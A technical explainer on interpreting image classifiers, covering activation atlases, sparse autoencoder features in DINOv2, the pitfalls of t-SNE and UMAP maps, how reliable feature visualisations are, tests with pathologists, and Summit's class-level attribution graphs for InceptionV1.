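Single photographs could be lucky choices, so Carter and colleagues ran a larger test. For each comparison, they took ten patches, including the one from their example, and pasted them into 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the original class. The classifier's label changed to the target class for about 2 in 5 photographs. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when they counted a photograph as a success if the patch worked in the best of the four corners and at the most effective size.

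That is a small gain for the extra attempts. If each corner had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed in 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of photographs. The actual rate was much lower, which suggests that when a patch failed in one corner of a photograph, it usually failed in the others too.

A patch can also change the result by covering part of the original object. The target classes were closely related to the original ones, so if a patch hides enough of a whale, the classifier may output "great white shark" merely because that class already ranked second. Carter and colleagues therefore compared each patch with a patch of random noise, which covers part of the photograph without adding an object. This comparison doesn't show whether a baseball has more effect than other objects would. Testing that would also require patches of objects that the atlas does not connect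 with sharks, such as shoes or teapots.

In the atlas, activations resembling a baseball had a higher estimated attribution to "great white shark" than to "grey whale". The patch test showed that adding certain objects to an image changes the network's answer, often in the predicted direction. Neither result establishes that the baseball acts through the detector identified in the atlas, or that the network relies on this detector when it sees a real shark. Suppressing the detector on photographs of sharks and measuring the "great white shark" logit would test the second claim.

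Carter and colleagues note limits to their result. They tested one model, not every comparison revealed a usable patch, and some of the patches they tried had little or no effect. They add that adversarial patches, which a computer optimises to fool a network, work far more reliably. Their own patches are interesting because people devised them from what they had understood about the model, after the atlas revealed weaknesses that nobody had known to look for.

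### Maps made of learned features

The 2019 recipe also works on transformers, as the pathology atlas of Gustav and colleagues shows, but many newer maps of image models use different units. Instead of averaging activations, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

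Here b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z measures how active that feature is. Most of the z values are zero. The list of directions is called a dictionary.

In the sandbar example, a dictionary with directions for sand and water describes the vector (1, 1) as "sand 1, water 1", which shows the two parts separately. But if the dictionary also has a sandbar direction at (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone can reproduce the vector with an activation of 1.41. Training favours this shorter description whether or not the model itself treats a sandbar as one thing, so a dictionary's features depend partly on how it was trained.

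Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a map of this kind for DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. DINOv2 has 256 patch tokens, a class token that summarises the image and, in this version, four register tokens, which don't correspond to any particular place in the image. The dictionary has 32,000 features and reproduces just over 88% of the variance in the last layer's activations. On average, at most about eight features are active per token. UMAP arranges the features on a plane. Clicking on a feature shows where it is active in an image, along with pictures optimised to activate it strongly.

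Because DINOv2 is not itself a classifier, Fel and colleagues attached linear readouts for classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. They scored each feature's importance to a task by multiplying its average activation by its weight in the readout. Classification used features from across the map, while the other two tasks used features from more compact regions. The top 50 features for outlining objects all followed edges and boundaries. Many of the most important depth features fell into three families, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and to changes in texture. Fel and colleagues identified these families by blurring, filtering and warping the images and recording which features changed, although many features reacted to several of the manipulations.

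Fel and colleagues call the most surprising features "Elsewhere" concepts. For rabbits, foxes and cats, among other classes, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. The feature disappeared when the animal was removed, so it was not simply detecting background. To find out what drove it, the researchers hid random parts of each image in 8,000 runs per explanation and, for each spot, averaged the feature's activation over the runs in which that spot stayed visible. The animal mattered most, so a map of where a feature is active may not show which part of the image drives it. The same problem may affect the water cells in the InceptionV1 atlas, since a vector from a patch of open water may also carry information about a nearby animal.

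### How the features are organised

Distance on the DINOv2 map is a weak guide to which features occur together. Fel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between how similar the features' directions were and how often the features were active on the same tokens. Some related features, such as those for white and black shirts, point in nearly opposite directions. Hundreds of features were active only on the register tokens, and those that the researchers inspected represented properties of the whole image, including its lighting, motion blur and artistic style. Three others were active across the entire dataset and encoded whether a token lay at the left, right or bottom of the image.

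Features in these models change with depth much as they do in InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on 6,600 hand-labelled features from all layers of three vision transformers, including DINOv2. Features in early layers mostly responded to colours, lines and other simple patterns, and those in later layers responded to objects and their parts. One early feature detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fitted within a single patch. A later one responded to the foreheads of many different animals. The second layer of one model had curve detectors that together covered every angle, like the family of curve detectors in InceptionV1.

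InceptionV1 and DINOv2 differ more in their last layers. InceptionV1's final layer looks much like a list of its classes. DINOv2 was trained without class labels, and some of its late features correspond to groups larger than a single class.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found 90 features at layer 36 of a 40-layer version of DINOv2 that each responded to a whole group of classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. At layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise found that DINOv2's features reflect ImageNet's category hierarchy in later layers.

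A map can also show when features form. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) plotted each feature on a grid of layers and training epochs, so both axes have a definite meaning. They matched features across the grid by checking whether the same images activated them strongly. The deeper layers settled first, and features changed layers mostly early in training, moving towards earlier layers more often than towards deeper ones.

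All these maps treat a feature as a single direction, and there is evidence that this is too narrow. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues trained dictionaries whose units are blocks of several directions. The length of a block's contribution shows how strongly a concept is present, and its direction within the block shows which version of the concept it is. For instance, a block could represent a curve at angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ). Curves at 0, 45 and 90 degrees would then be (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), which have the same length but different directions. In InceptionV1, one block covered all the orientations that are split across the known curve detectors.

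In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the average block used about three dimensions even when it had 16 available. One block ran smoothly from leafy cabbages to cauliflower florets, along a path through the model's own activation space, unlike the fruit path in the 2019 atlas. Another block tracked brightness: when Fel, Jacobs and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects under a moving simulated sun, the block's strength followed the measured brightness regardless of the object.

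*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes the related but more speculative idea that each token is a sum of mixtures. A token might be mostly "rabbit" among animals, mostly "brown" among colours and mostly "fluffy" among textures, with the weights in each group adding to 1. Fel, Wang and colleagues report that about ten reference points per image reproduced its tokens more accurately than their dictionary did, which they describe as preliminary evidence, specific to one model.

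Researchers still disagree about how well people can understand dictionary features. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 16 non-experts and the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups of raters found the features clearer than the neurons at every layer. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They had a language model describe a feature from captions of image patches and then predict its activation on other patches. Across 27 combinations of dictionary, vision model and dataset, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations never exceeded 0.44, although the dictionaries reproduced at least 89% of the variance. The low correlations may partly be due to the captions, which lose visual detail. Other common measures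 of interpretability did not agree with this score, and mostly did not agree with each other.

Dictionaries can also split one visible thing into several features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) compared DINOv2 features with outlines of the objects and regions in photographs. A dictionary that accounted for the arrangement of image patches matched the outlines better than a standard one, scoring 65.4 against 57.5.

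## How an atlas can mislead and how to check it

Every step in making an atlas loses information, and some steps can create patterns that the network doesn't contain. Whoever made the atlas can detect most of these errors by comparing it with the original vectors, which they still have.

### Distances, gaps and paths

t-SNE and UMAP mainly preserve near neighbours, so long distances on a map mean little. De Bodt and colleagues warn that the distance between two clusters does not indicate how far apart they are in the original space, and advise leaving tick marks off the axes so that readers don't try to measure it. Fruit lies between people and animals in the mixed4c atlas, but this doesn't mean that the layer represents fruit as something between the two.

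Gaps between clusters are also unreliable. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that any clustered t-SNE map could equally have come from data whose clusters are barely separated. This is because t-SNE's similarities stay the same if we add a constant to every squared distance. Suppose B and C lie at squared distances of 1 and 9 from A, and the width σ is 1. Their similarities to A are then 0.98 and 0.02. Adding 100 to every squared distance multiplies each numerator by exp(−50), which cancels when we divide by their sum. The similarities are still 0.98 and 0.02, although the distances are now 10.05 and 10.44. C was three times as far from A as B was and is now only 4% farther, but t-SNE draws the same map.

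Bergam and colleagues used this property to build an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 cells. The clusters in the impostor dataset were much less separated, but the two t-SNE maps were almost indistinguishable. Each point's neighbours were in the same order in both datasets.

UMAP's weights are similar in that they depend only on how much farther away a neighbour is than the nearest one. Neighbours at distances of 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.3 get the same weights as neighbours at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. A gap on either kind of map therefore suggests that the points on one side have few near neighbours on the other, but it doesn't show how far apart the two sides are in the original data.

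A map can even show a gap where the data has none. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) sampled 500 points from two overlapping clouds and made a t-SNE map of them. They then moved an extra point in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other and tracked its best position on the map. Near the middle, moving the point by 1% of the distance between the centres made its position on the map jump from one cluster to the other.

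The same thing happens with image classifiers. Liu and colleagues mapped the activations of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on small photographs from ten classes. Many photographs with ambiguous content ended up in clean, well-separated clusters. When they added pictures of textures, which belong to none of the ten classes, some landed in the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. An atlas averages the activations in each cell, so it would blend those textures with the objects in these clusters.

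Maps also separate points that belong together. *EmbedOR* (2025) compared maps of 25,000 images of handwritten digits and of clothing, using a measure of closeness that takes the shape of the data into account. Both t-SNE and UMAP stretched the distances between points that were close by this measure, and UMAP separated some of them drastically. Two distant regions of an atlas that look alike may therefore be a single region that the layout split.

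Paths that look smooth on the map can also mislead. Suppose three cells in a row on the map have averages of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 1). In the original space, this path goes 5.7 units out and 5 units back, and ends 1 unit from where it started. The paths through fruit and crowds that Carter and colleagues drew on their finished map could have this problem. Checking them requires only the cell averages. The steps between consecutive cells should be small compared with typical distances in the layer, and the distance from the start should grow along the path.

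### Checking the layout

The easiest check is to repeat the layout with several random seeds. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes two UMAP maps of the same data with the same default settings. One splits a class into two pieces with another class between them, and the other doesn't. A reader who saw only the map with the split might conclude that the class has two subtypes.

The settings should vary too. In Liu and colleagues' two-cloud example, a perplexity of 5 split the map into many small clusters that were not in the data, but a perplexity of 50 did not. They propose a score for how sensitive each point's position is to a tiny change in its vector. As the perplexity rises, the highest scores fall quickly and then level off. Liu and colleagues recommend a perplexity near the point where the scores start to level off. A much higher perplexity can merge clusters that are separate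 in the data.

Researchers who try many settings may be tempted to keep the most attractive map. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) mapped a hidden layer of a network that separates real astronomical events from false detections. They report that they tried 20 combinations of UMAP settings and picked one by how widely the points spread out. They state that this only avoids collapsed pictures and does not measure quality. Publishing some of the other maps alongside the chosen one would let readers see which patterns depend on the settings.

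A pattern that appears in every run can still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake each time. *UMAP* reports a stability test in which McInnes, Healy and Melville mapped random subsamples of a million-point dataset, then shifted, rotated and scaled each map to fit the map of the full data. UMAP was much more stable than t-SNE. With a 5% subsample, its error per point was lower than t-SNE's at any sample size. But *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) shows that UMAP altered a ring that was already two-dimensional, even though the optimisation started from the correct layout.

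Neighbour preservation tests accuracy more directly. For each vector, we find the ten nearest neighbours in the original space and the ten nearest on the map, and count how many appear in both lists. If three do, the score is 0.3. Among 100,000 vectors, two random lists of ten would share 0.001 neighbours on average, so sharing three is far better than chance. But seven of the vector's ten nearest neighbours on the map are still not among its ten nearest in the original space. De Bodt and colleagues use the average of this score to compare methods, but note that the best achievable value for a dataset is usually unknown, so no threshold separates good maps from bad ones. They measure large-scale accuracy separately, as the correlation between distances on the map and distances in the original space. On this measure, PCA, an older linear method, did better than t-SNE and UMAP.

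An average score can conceal bad regions. One local measure is the ratio

δ = d / D

where D is the average distance between a point and its neighbours in the original space and d is the average distance on the map. If two neighbourhoods both have D = 4, but d is 2 in one and 8 in the other, the map magnifies the second four times as much as the first. The paper *FADEx* (2026) introduces a related score that is below 1 where a map shrinks a neighbourhood and above 1 where it stretches one. For UMAP maps of seven datasets, the score's correlation with δ was between 0.7 and 1 on five and moderate on the other two. Colouring the cells of an atlas by such a score would show readers which regions to distrust.

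### Averages that match no input

De Bodt and colleagues advise against running further computations on a two-dimensional map, because its errors carry over into the results. Averaging the vectors in each square of the map is one such computation. If the layout has put unrelated vectors in the same square, their average may resemble none of them.

Suppose that one neuron responds to fur and another to printed text, and that a cell contains the vectors (4, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 4). Their average is (2, 2), which points 45 degrees away from every vector in the cell (a cosine of 0.71). The inversion might show furry text, although none of the photographs contained any. A cell with four copies of (2, 2) would produce the same picture, which would accurately represent that cell.

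Averaging can also hide a minority of the activations in a cell. If a cell has 95 copies of (4, 0) and five of (0, 4), the average is (3.8, 0.2). Its cosine with the five text vectors is only 0.05, so the picture shows fur with no sign of text. This matters most for unusual activations. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot place one point far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. The most unusual vector in a sample, which might be the most informative, can therefore be averaged with vectors it barely resembles and leave no visible trace in the picture.

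To detect mixed cells, we can compute the average cosine between a cell's members and their mean. It is 0.71 in the cell with half fur and half text, and 1 in the cell with four identical vectors. Real activation vectors never point in exactly the same direction, and because a ReLU removes negative values, even unrelated ones have a cosine of at least zero. We therefore need to compare the result with a baseline, such as the average for the same number of vectors chosen at random from the whole layer. If the cell's average is hardly higher than the random group's, its picture is not very trustworthy.

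Dividing the cell in two with k-means and inverting each half would expose the mixture of fur and text. The mixture is harder to detect in the cell with five text vectors, because the average cosine is still close to 1. The best check there is to look at the photographs behind a random selection of members and behind those farthest from the average. The photographs nearest to the average would match the picture even if others in the cell did not.

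### What the sample and the map leave out

Even a large sample can miss a rare feature. Suppose some detail occurs in one of every 10,000 images and covers 2 of the 196 positions in mixed4c. A million images include about 100 of them, but the procedure takes only one random position from each image. The expected number of vectors from the detail is therefore 100 × 2 / 196, or about 1, which is too few to fill a cell. A reader therefore can't tell from an empty region whether the network has a detector for that detail.

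To check whether an atlas covers a particular detail, a reader can collect photographs of it, record the activation vectors at all positions, and measure the distance from each to the nearest sampled vector. If these distances are much larger than the usual distances between neighbouring samples, the atlas doesn't cover the detail. The same test shows whether an atlas made from ImageNet is relevant to images from another source, such as a hospital or a security camera.

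An atlas also can't show every combination of features. A layer with 30 independent features, each either present or absent, has about a billion (2³⁰) combinations, a thousand times the number of vectors in a large atlas, so the atlas leaves out nearly all of them. It also doesn't separate vectors into their component features, so a reader who has seen cells for wet dogs and dry cats can't work out how the layer would represent a wet cat. Dictionaries of features are better suited to that question.

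Comparing atlases is harder still, because no two have the same coordinates. Carter and colleagues note that similar features appear at random locations in the maps of different layers, and that it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models. Atlases are therefore a poor tool for checking how a change to the training procedure affected a model.

Activation vectors are hard to compare between networks, partly because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. If we swap two neurons in a layer along with all their weights, the network classifies every image as before, but a vector that was (4, 0) becomes (0, 4). We can avoid this problem by running the same photographs through both networks, finding each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in each network's activation space, and counting the overlap. Swapping neurons leaves the overlap at 100%, while a real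 change in which photographs have similar activations lowers it. The method also works for two layers of one network, and it doesn't need a map.

### Whether the images show what the network responds to

Even if a cell's average is accurate, its picture is informative only to the extent that the network processes it like a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this for InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They generated images that maximised the logits of its classes and recorded the activations at each layer. If a generated cat shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do.

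Geirhos and colleagues measured how similar two sets of activations were with a rank correlation, and rescaled the result so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two of different classes score 0. Suppose the correlations at some layer are 0.5 within a class and 0.3 between classes. If generated cats and photographs of cats have a correlation of 0.32, the score is (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. The actual scores were close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a generated cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane was. Other measures of similarity gave the same result, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

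The test by Geirhos and colleagues used images made for the last layer, whereas an atlas picture is optimised to match an average of real activations at a chosen layer. The picture may reach that match through unusual activations in earlier layers, and it may affect later layers differently from the photographs in the cell. Both possibilities are easy to test by running the picture through the network and comparing its activations with those of the photographs, layer by layer. Passing would not prove the picture reliable, since Geirhos and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient. They also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while hardly changing how it treats ordinary photographs.

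Geirhos and colleagues then asked when a visualisation could be guaranteed to help. Suppose we know which input activates a unit most, which activates it least, and how strongly each does so. If we predict the midpoint for every other input, we are never wrong by more than half the range. They proved that for neural networks in general, including those trained in the usual way, no method of using this information can guarantee a smaller error. No such method can even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

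Units with the same visualisations can respond differently to the same input. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of two inputs between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1. All such units reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so they have the same visualisations. But for the input (1, 0), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an activation of 0.9, while weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.1. Among the kinds of function in the paper's overview, only constant functions and linear functions of a single input let us reliably predict activations from visualisations. If we know that a function changes slowly enough, we can at least tell which extreme a new activation is closer to.

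The theorem concerns the worst case over all inputs, so it doesn't show how useful the images are for trained networks and natural photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). They showed participants generated images for a channel of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In trials that used real photographs with extreme activations instead, they were right 92% of the time.

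This task may favour photographs. If a channel responds to fur, photographs of dogs help people pick out other photographs of dogs, even if they never realise that the fur is what matters. A generated image is supposed to isolate the cause. To test that, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) asked participants which of two patches of a photograph would change a unit's activation more if covered. They were right about 60% of the time without help and about two thirds of the time with generated images, but real photographs helped them about as much. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine models, including newer networks, and found none whose units people understood better than those of InceptionV1.

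Defenders also reply that they never meant the images to stand alone. *Feature Visualization* warned in 2017 that the technique would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and *Zoom In* supported its claims about curve detectors with photographs, artificial test images and an analysis of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree. They recommend using generated images for exploration, always together with other evidence, and not to confirm a hypothesis. The disagreement is therefore mostly about claims that rest on the images alone, as many readings of atlases do.

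Researchers have since tried to make the images more natural. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) describe an image as a sum of waves, as the atlas notebook does, but fix the strength of each wave at its average in real photographs and optimise only how the waves line up. This stops the optimisation from filling the image with fine patterns that photographs rarely contain. The network can still process a natural-looking image differently from a real photograph. Geirhos and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new method to run their layer-by-layer comparison on it. They also suggest changing the networks, for example by making them more linear, so that their most extreme responses reveal more about the rest of their behaviour.

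### Atlases in front of pathologists

Gustav and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far of whether experts can read an atlas. They used UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of stained tissue, and trained a linear classifier on top of it without changing its weights. They used two sets of images. The first contained 100,000 patches from colorectal cancer slides, labelled with nine kinds of tissue, such as fat, muscle, mucus and tumour. The second came from tumours of eleven cancer types, from which they also made easier sets of five and eight types.

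For most atlases, they recorded the class token at layer 14 of 24, arranged the vectors with t-SNE and laid a 10 × 10 grid over the tissue map and a 20 × 20 grid over the cancer maps. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, then independently assigned a class to each picture or marked it as uncertain. Nobody could say what the correct answer was, since a cell may combine several classes. The researchers therefore measured how far the pathologists agreed with each other, using Fleiss' kappa:

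κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If pairs of pathologists agree on 70% of the pictures and chance alone would produce 40% agreement, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa was 0.58 for the nine tissues. The set of five cancer types contained colon cancer, rectal cancer, sarcoma, lymphoma and melanoma. Kappa for this set was 0.82 when colon and rectal cancer counted as one group, which left four visually distinct groups, but 0.59 when they counted separately. Even with the adenocarcinomas (cancers that arise from glandular tissue) merged into one group, kappa was only 0.30 for the set of eight types and 0.37 for the set of eleven. With all eleven types separate, it was 0.11.

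The pathologists' kappa was higher on real tissue patches, at 0.75, so the atlas pictures lost some of what makes tissues recognisable. Images that maximised a single class's logit did worse, at 0.31. Gustav and colleagues also labelled each cell automatically by its average attribution, and for the easier tasks these labels agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other. Some automatic measures of visual similarity came close, but a measure based on the distance to each class's distribution of features agreed with the experts barely more than chance.

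Gustav and colleagues attribute the low agreement on cancer subtypes to the tissue itself, because the experts also disagreed more about real patches of those types. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. The classifier identified the correct type out of all eleven for 86% of patches, so the network has information that separates the subtypes. Either that information forms only after layer 14, or the averaging and inversion lose it, or the pictures show it and pathologists don't use it. A low kappa alone therefore doesn't show that the network confuses the subtypes.

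Conversely, a high kappa doesn't show that the network uses what the experts recognise. Imagine that a layer represents both gland shape and stain colour, and that slides of one cancer happen to come from a hospital with a redder stain. The classifier might learn to rely on colour alone. A cell for that cancer would show reddish glands, all four pathologists would name the cancer from the shape of the glands, and kappa would be 1. But the classifier would fail on slides from a hospital with a paler stain. The pathologists' agreement shows that the picture resembles a kind of tissue they know. To test whether the network depends on the glands, we would have to remove the gland information from the layer, or change the glands in the slide, and see whether the logit falls. Gustav and colleagues make a similar distinction, treating agreement as consistency of interpretation rather than validation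 of the model, and calling the atlases exploratory summaries rather than causal explanations.

### A checklist for judging an atlas

1. **Sample:** Do the images come from the same source as those the question is about, and would the feature in question occur often enough to fill a cell?
2. **Stability:** Does the pattern survive several seeds, a range of neighbour settings and a change from UMAP to t-SNE?
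3. **Neighbours:** In the region of interest, what share of each vector's nearest neighbours on the map are also its neighbours in the original space?
4. **Cells:** Are the members much closer to their average than randomly chosen vectors are to theirs, and what do the photographs behind random members show?
5. **Pictures:** When the generated image goes back through the network, does it reproduce the target vector, and does it activate other layers as the cell's photographs do?
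6. **Labels:** Is the attribution to the top class clearly larger than to the next few, or could a small change reorder them?
7. **Use by the network:** Has anyone changed the feature, in the photograph or inside the network, and found the predicted change in the output, as in the patch experiment with the baseball?

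## Class-level attribution graphs in a convolutional network

Hohman and colleagues designed their system, Summit, to show the connections between layers that an activation atlas leaves out. For InceptionV1, Summit draws one graph for each of the 1,000 classes, using all the training images of that class, about 1,200 on average. The vertices are channels from all nine main blocks, and the edges connect channels in neighbouring blocks.

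### How Summit builds a graph

Summit first finds the channels that respond most strongly to a class. For each image, it takes each channel's largest activation at any position. Hohman and colleagues prefer this maximum to an average because an average dilutes small features. In a 14-by-14 map, a single activation of 10 surrounded by zeros has an average of about 0.05.

Summit then divides each maximum by the sum of the maxima in the layer and records the strongest channels until their combined share passes 3%. If all 512 channels of mixed4c had equal maxima, this would take 16 channels. In practice a few channels are much stronger than the rest, so Summit records fewer. A channel's count is the number of images in the class for which Summit records it.

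The next step measures how much each channel contributes to the channels of the following layer. A convolutional layer computes an output channel by sliding a kernel, a small block of weights, over its input. The kernel has one slice for each input channel, and the layer adds up the results:

Yⱼ = Σᵢ Xᵢ ∗ Kᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢ is input channel i, Kᵢⱼ is the slice that links it to output channel j, and ∗ is convolution. Each term of the sum is a map of one input channel's contribution at each position. Summit defines the influence of i on j as the largest value in that map. For example, if a row of activations is 0, 3, 6, 0 and the slice is (0.5, 1), the contributions are 3, 7.5 and 3, so the influence is 7.5.

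For each output channel, Summit records the five inputs with the largest influence. An edge's weight is the number of images in the class for which the input was among those five. Some connections in InceptionV1 pass through an inner layer, and Summit gives such a path the smaller of its two edge weights.

The full graph has a few thousand vertices and a few hundred thousand edges, far too many to read. Summit ranks the vertices with Personalized PageRank, which scores each vertex by how often a random walker would visit it. At each step the walker either follows an edge, chosen in proportion to its weight, or jumps to a vertex, chosen in proportion to its channel's count divided by the highest count in that layer. After 100 iterations, Summit keeps just enough of the highest-scoring channels in each layer to make up 7.5% of the layer's total score.

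On screen, each channel appears as a generated picture whose size shows the channel's count. Thicker lines represent heavier edges. Pointing at a channel shows the ten image patches that activate it most. Computing the graphs for all 1,000 classes took less than 24 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

### A miniature with two layers and three images

Suppose the earlier of two layers has channels for scales, fingers and grass, and the later one has channels for a fish's body and for hands holding a fish. Summit's thresholds would be too strict for so few channels, so we record channels until they pass half the total and keep only the strongest influence on each later channel. Each kernel slice is a single weight. The hands channel has weights of 1 from scales, 2 from fingers and −1 from grass, and the body channel has a weight of 1 from scales only.

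| Photograph | Maximum for scales | Maximum for fingers | Maximum for grass | Recorded | Influence on hands: scales, fingers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 | fingers | 3, 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | scales and fingers | 4, 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 | scales | 7, 4 |

Scales and fingers each get a count of 2, and grass gets 0. Fingers have the strongest influence on the hands channel in two photographs and scales in one, so the edges to that channel from fingers and scales have weights of 2 and 1. The edge from scales to the body channel has a weight of 3. Grass has an influence of 0 because its contribution is negative wherever there is grass, so the maximum comes from a spot without any.

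If all the features peak at the same spot, the hands channel reaches 14, 10 and 10, and the body channel reaches 3, 4 and 7. The hands channel alone exceeds half the total in all three cases, so its count is 3 and the body channel's is 0. The walker's preferences are therefore 1 for scales, fingers and hands, and 0 for grass and body.

If the walker follows an edge 85% of the time, in either direction, and jumps otherwise, the scores are 0.30 for hands, 0.29 for scales, 0.22 for fingers, 0.19 for body and 0 for grass. If we keep the highest-scoring channels in each layer until their combined score passes 60% of the layer's total, we keep only hands in the later layer, and both scales and fingers in the earlier one. In the finished graph, scales and fingers feed into hands holding a fish. Fingers influenced the hands channel more often than scales did, but scales score higher because they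 also connect to the body channel, which the finished graph leaves out.

### Tench, strawberry and drum

In the graph for "tench", Hohman and colleagues found many channels for fingers, hands and people in the early layers, but none for fish or water. The first channels for fish and scales appear at mixed4d, and they respond to the fish's body, not to its eyes, face or fins. They feed into the channel for hands holding a fish. Most of the training photographs show a person holding up the fish, which explains the pattern.

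For comparison, Hohman and colleagues looked at the graph for "lionfish", a fish that people don't normally hold because its spines are venomous. It has no channels for people and few for parts of fish. Most of its channels respond to textures such as stripes and quills, and these channels feed a late channel for orange fish in water. So the channels for people in the tench graph don't appear for every fish class.

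A different network learned the same association. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) studied networks that score small patches of an image separately. The patches that counted as evidence for "tench" often showed fingers against a greenish background. This makes it plausible that InceptionV1 also treats fingers as evidence for tench.

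The graph can't show that the tench prediction depends on the hands channel, although Hohman and colleagues describe it that way. Summit never uses the class's logit. Its graph stops at mixed5b, and the class only determines which images are used. If we zeroed all the weights connecting mixed5b to the "tench" logit, the network could no longer recognise a tench, but Summit would draw the same graph. A direct test, which Hohman and colleagues don't report, would be to set the hands channel to zero on photographs of tench and measure how far the logit falls.

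The contrast between "strawberry" and "drum" has a similar weakness. At mixed5a, the strawberry graph has a few large channels and the drum graph has many smaller ones. Hohman and colleagues conclude that the layer already has specific detectors for strawberries but must combine several detectors to recognise a drum. However, the photographs of drums may be more varied. If a third of them showed drum kits, a third hand drums and a third marching bands, and a different channel responded to each kind, the graph would have three medium-sized channels even though only one was active in any photograph. Counting how often two channels are among the strongest for the same image would distinguish the two explanations.

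A high count doesn't make a channel relevant to the class either. Hohman and colleagues found five channels that were strongly active whatever the image showed, including one in mixed3a that responds to the image's frame. They excluded these channels and recomputed all the graphs. The channels could be spotted because a frame is obviously irrelevant. A channel that responds to blurred backgrounds might be just as uninformative, but it would look meaningful and stay in the graph.

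### What the edges leave out

Because the edges are counts, they don't show how large a contribution was. If the five largest contributions to a channel are 50, 4, 3, 2 and 1, each adds the same amount to its edge. Summit also records five inputs for every channel in every image, even when the channel receiving them stays inactive.

Using the maximum also discards most inhibition, as happened to grass in the miniature. The largest value for an input that only suppresses a channel is zero, where it has no effect, so it will rarely be among the top five. But inhibition is important in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found that its curve detectors receive negative weights from earlier detectors for curves of the opposite orientation. They also found separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other over three layers.

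A graph that shows only positive contributions could give prominence to background features that negative weights cancel. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) reconstructed images from the last-stage channels of four convolutional networks, weighting each channel by its weight for the predicted class. The channels with positive weights reproduced both the object and the background, and so did those with negative weights. Only their sum was concentrated on the object, because much of the background cancelled out. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) measures each edge by setting the source channel to zero, but it too counts negative effects as zero.

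Later work on class-level circuits shows how one could check a graph like Summit's. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) selected the top channels for a class 1,000 times, deleting each image with 60% probability each time, and kept only the channels selected in more than 95% of the runs. For "digital watch", the stable channels responded to watch faces and dials, while the unstable ones mostly responded to hands, wrists and other incidental things. But this filter would probably not remove the hands from the tench graph, because they appear in most of the photographs.

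Anani and colleagues then set all channels outside a circuit to zero. With the stable circuits, the network still recognised 95% of a class's images on average, compared with 83% with the unfiltered ones. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always output that class would have scored 100%.

*Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (Andrade and Konkle, 2025) avoids this problem by subtracting false alarms from the score. It extends the method of *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022), which removes connections while trying to preserve what a unit does. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, Andrade and Konkle removed an average of 45% of the connections for each class and kept 90.9% of the original accuracy.

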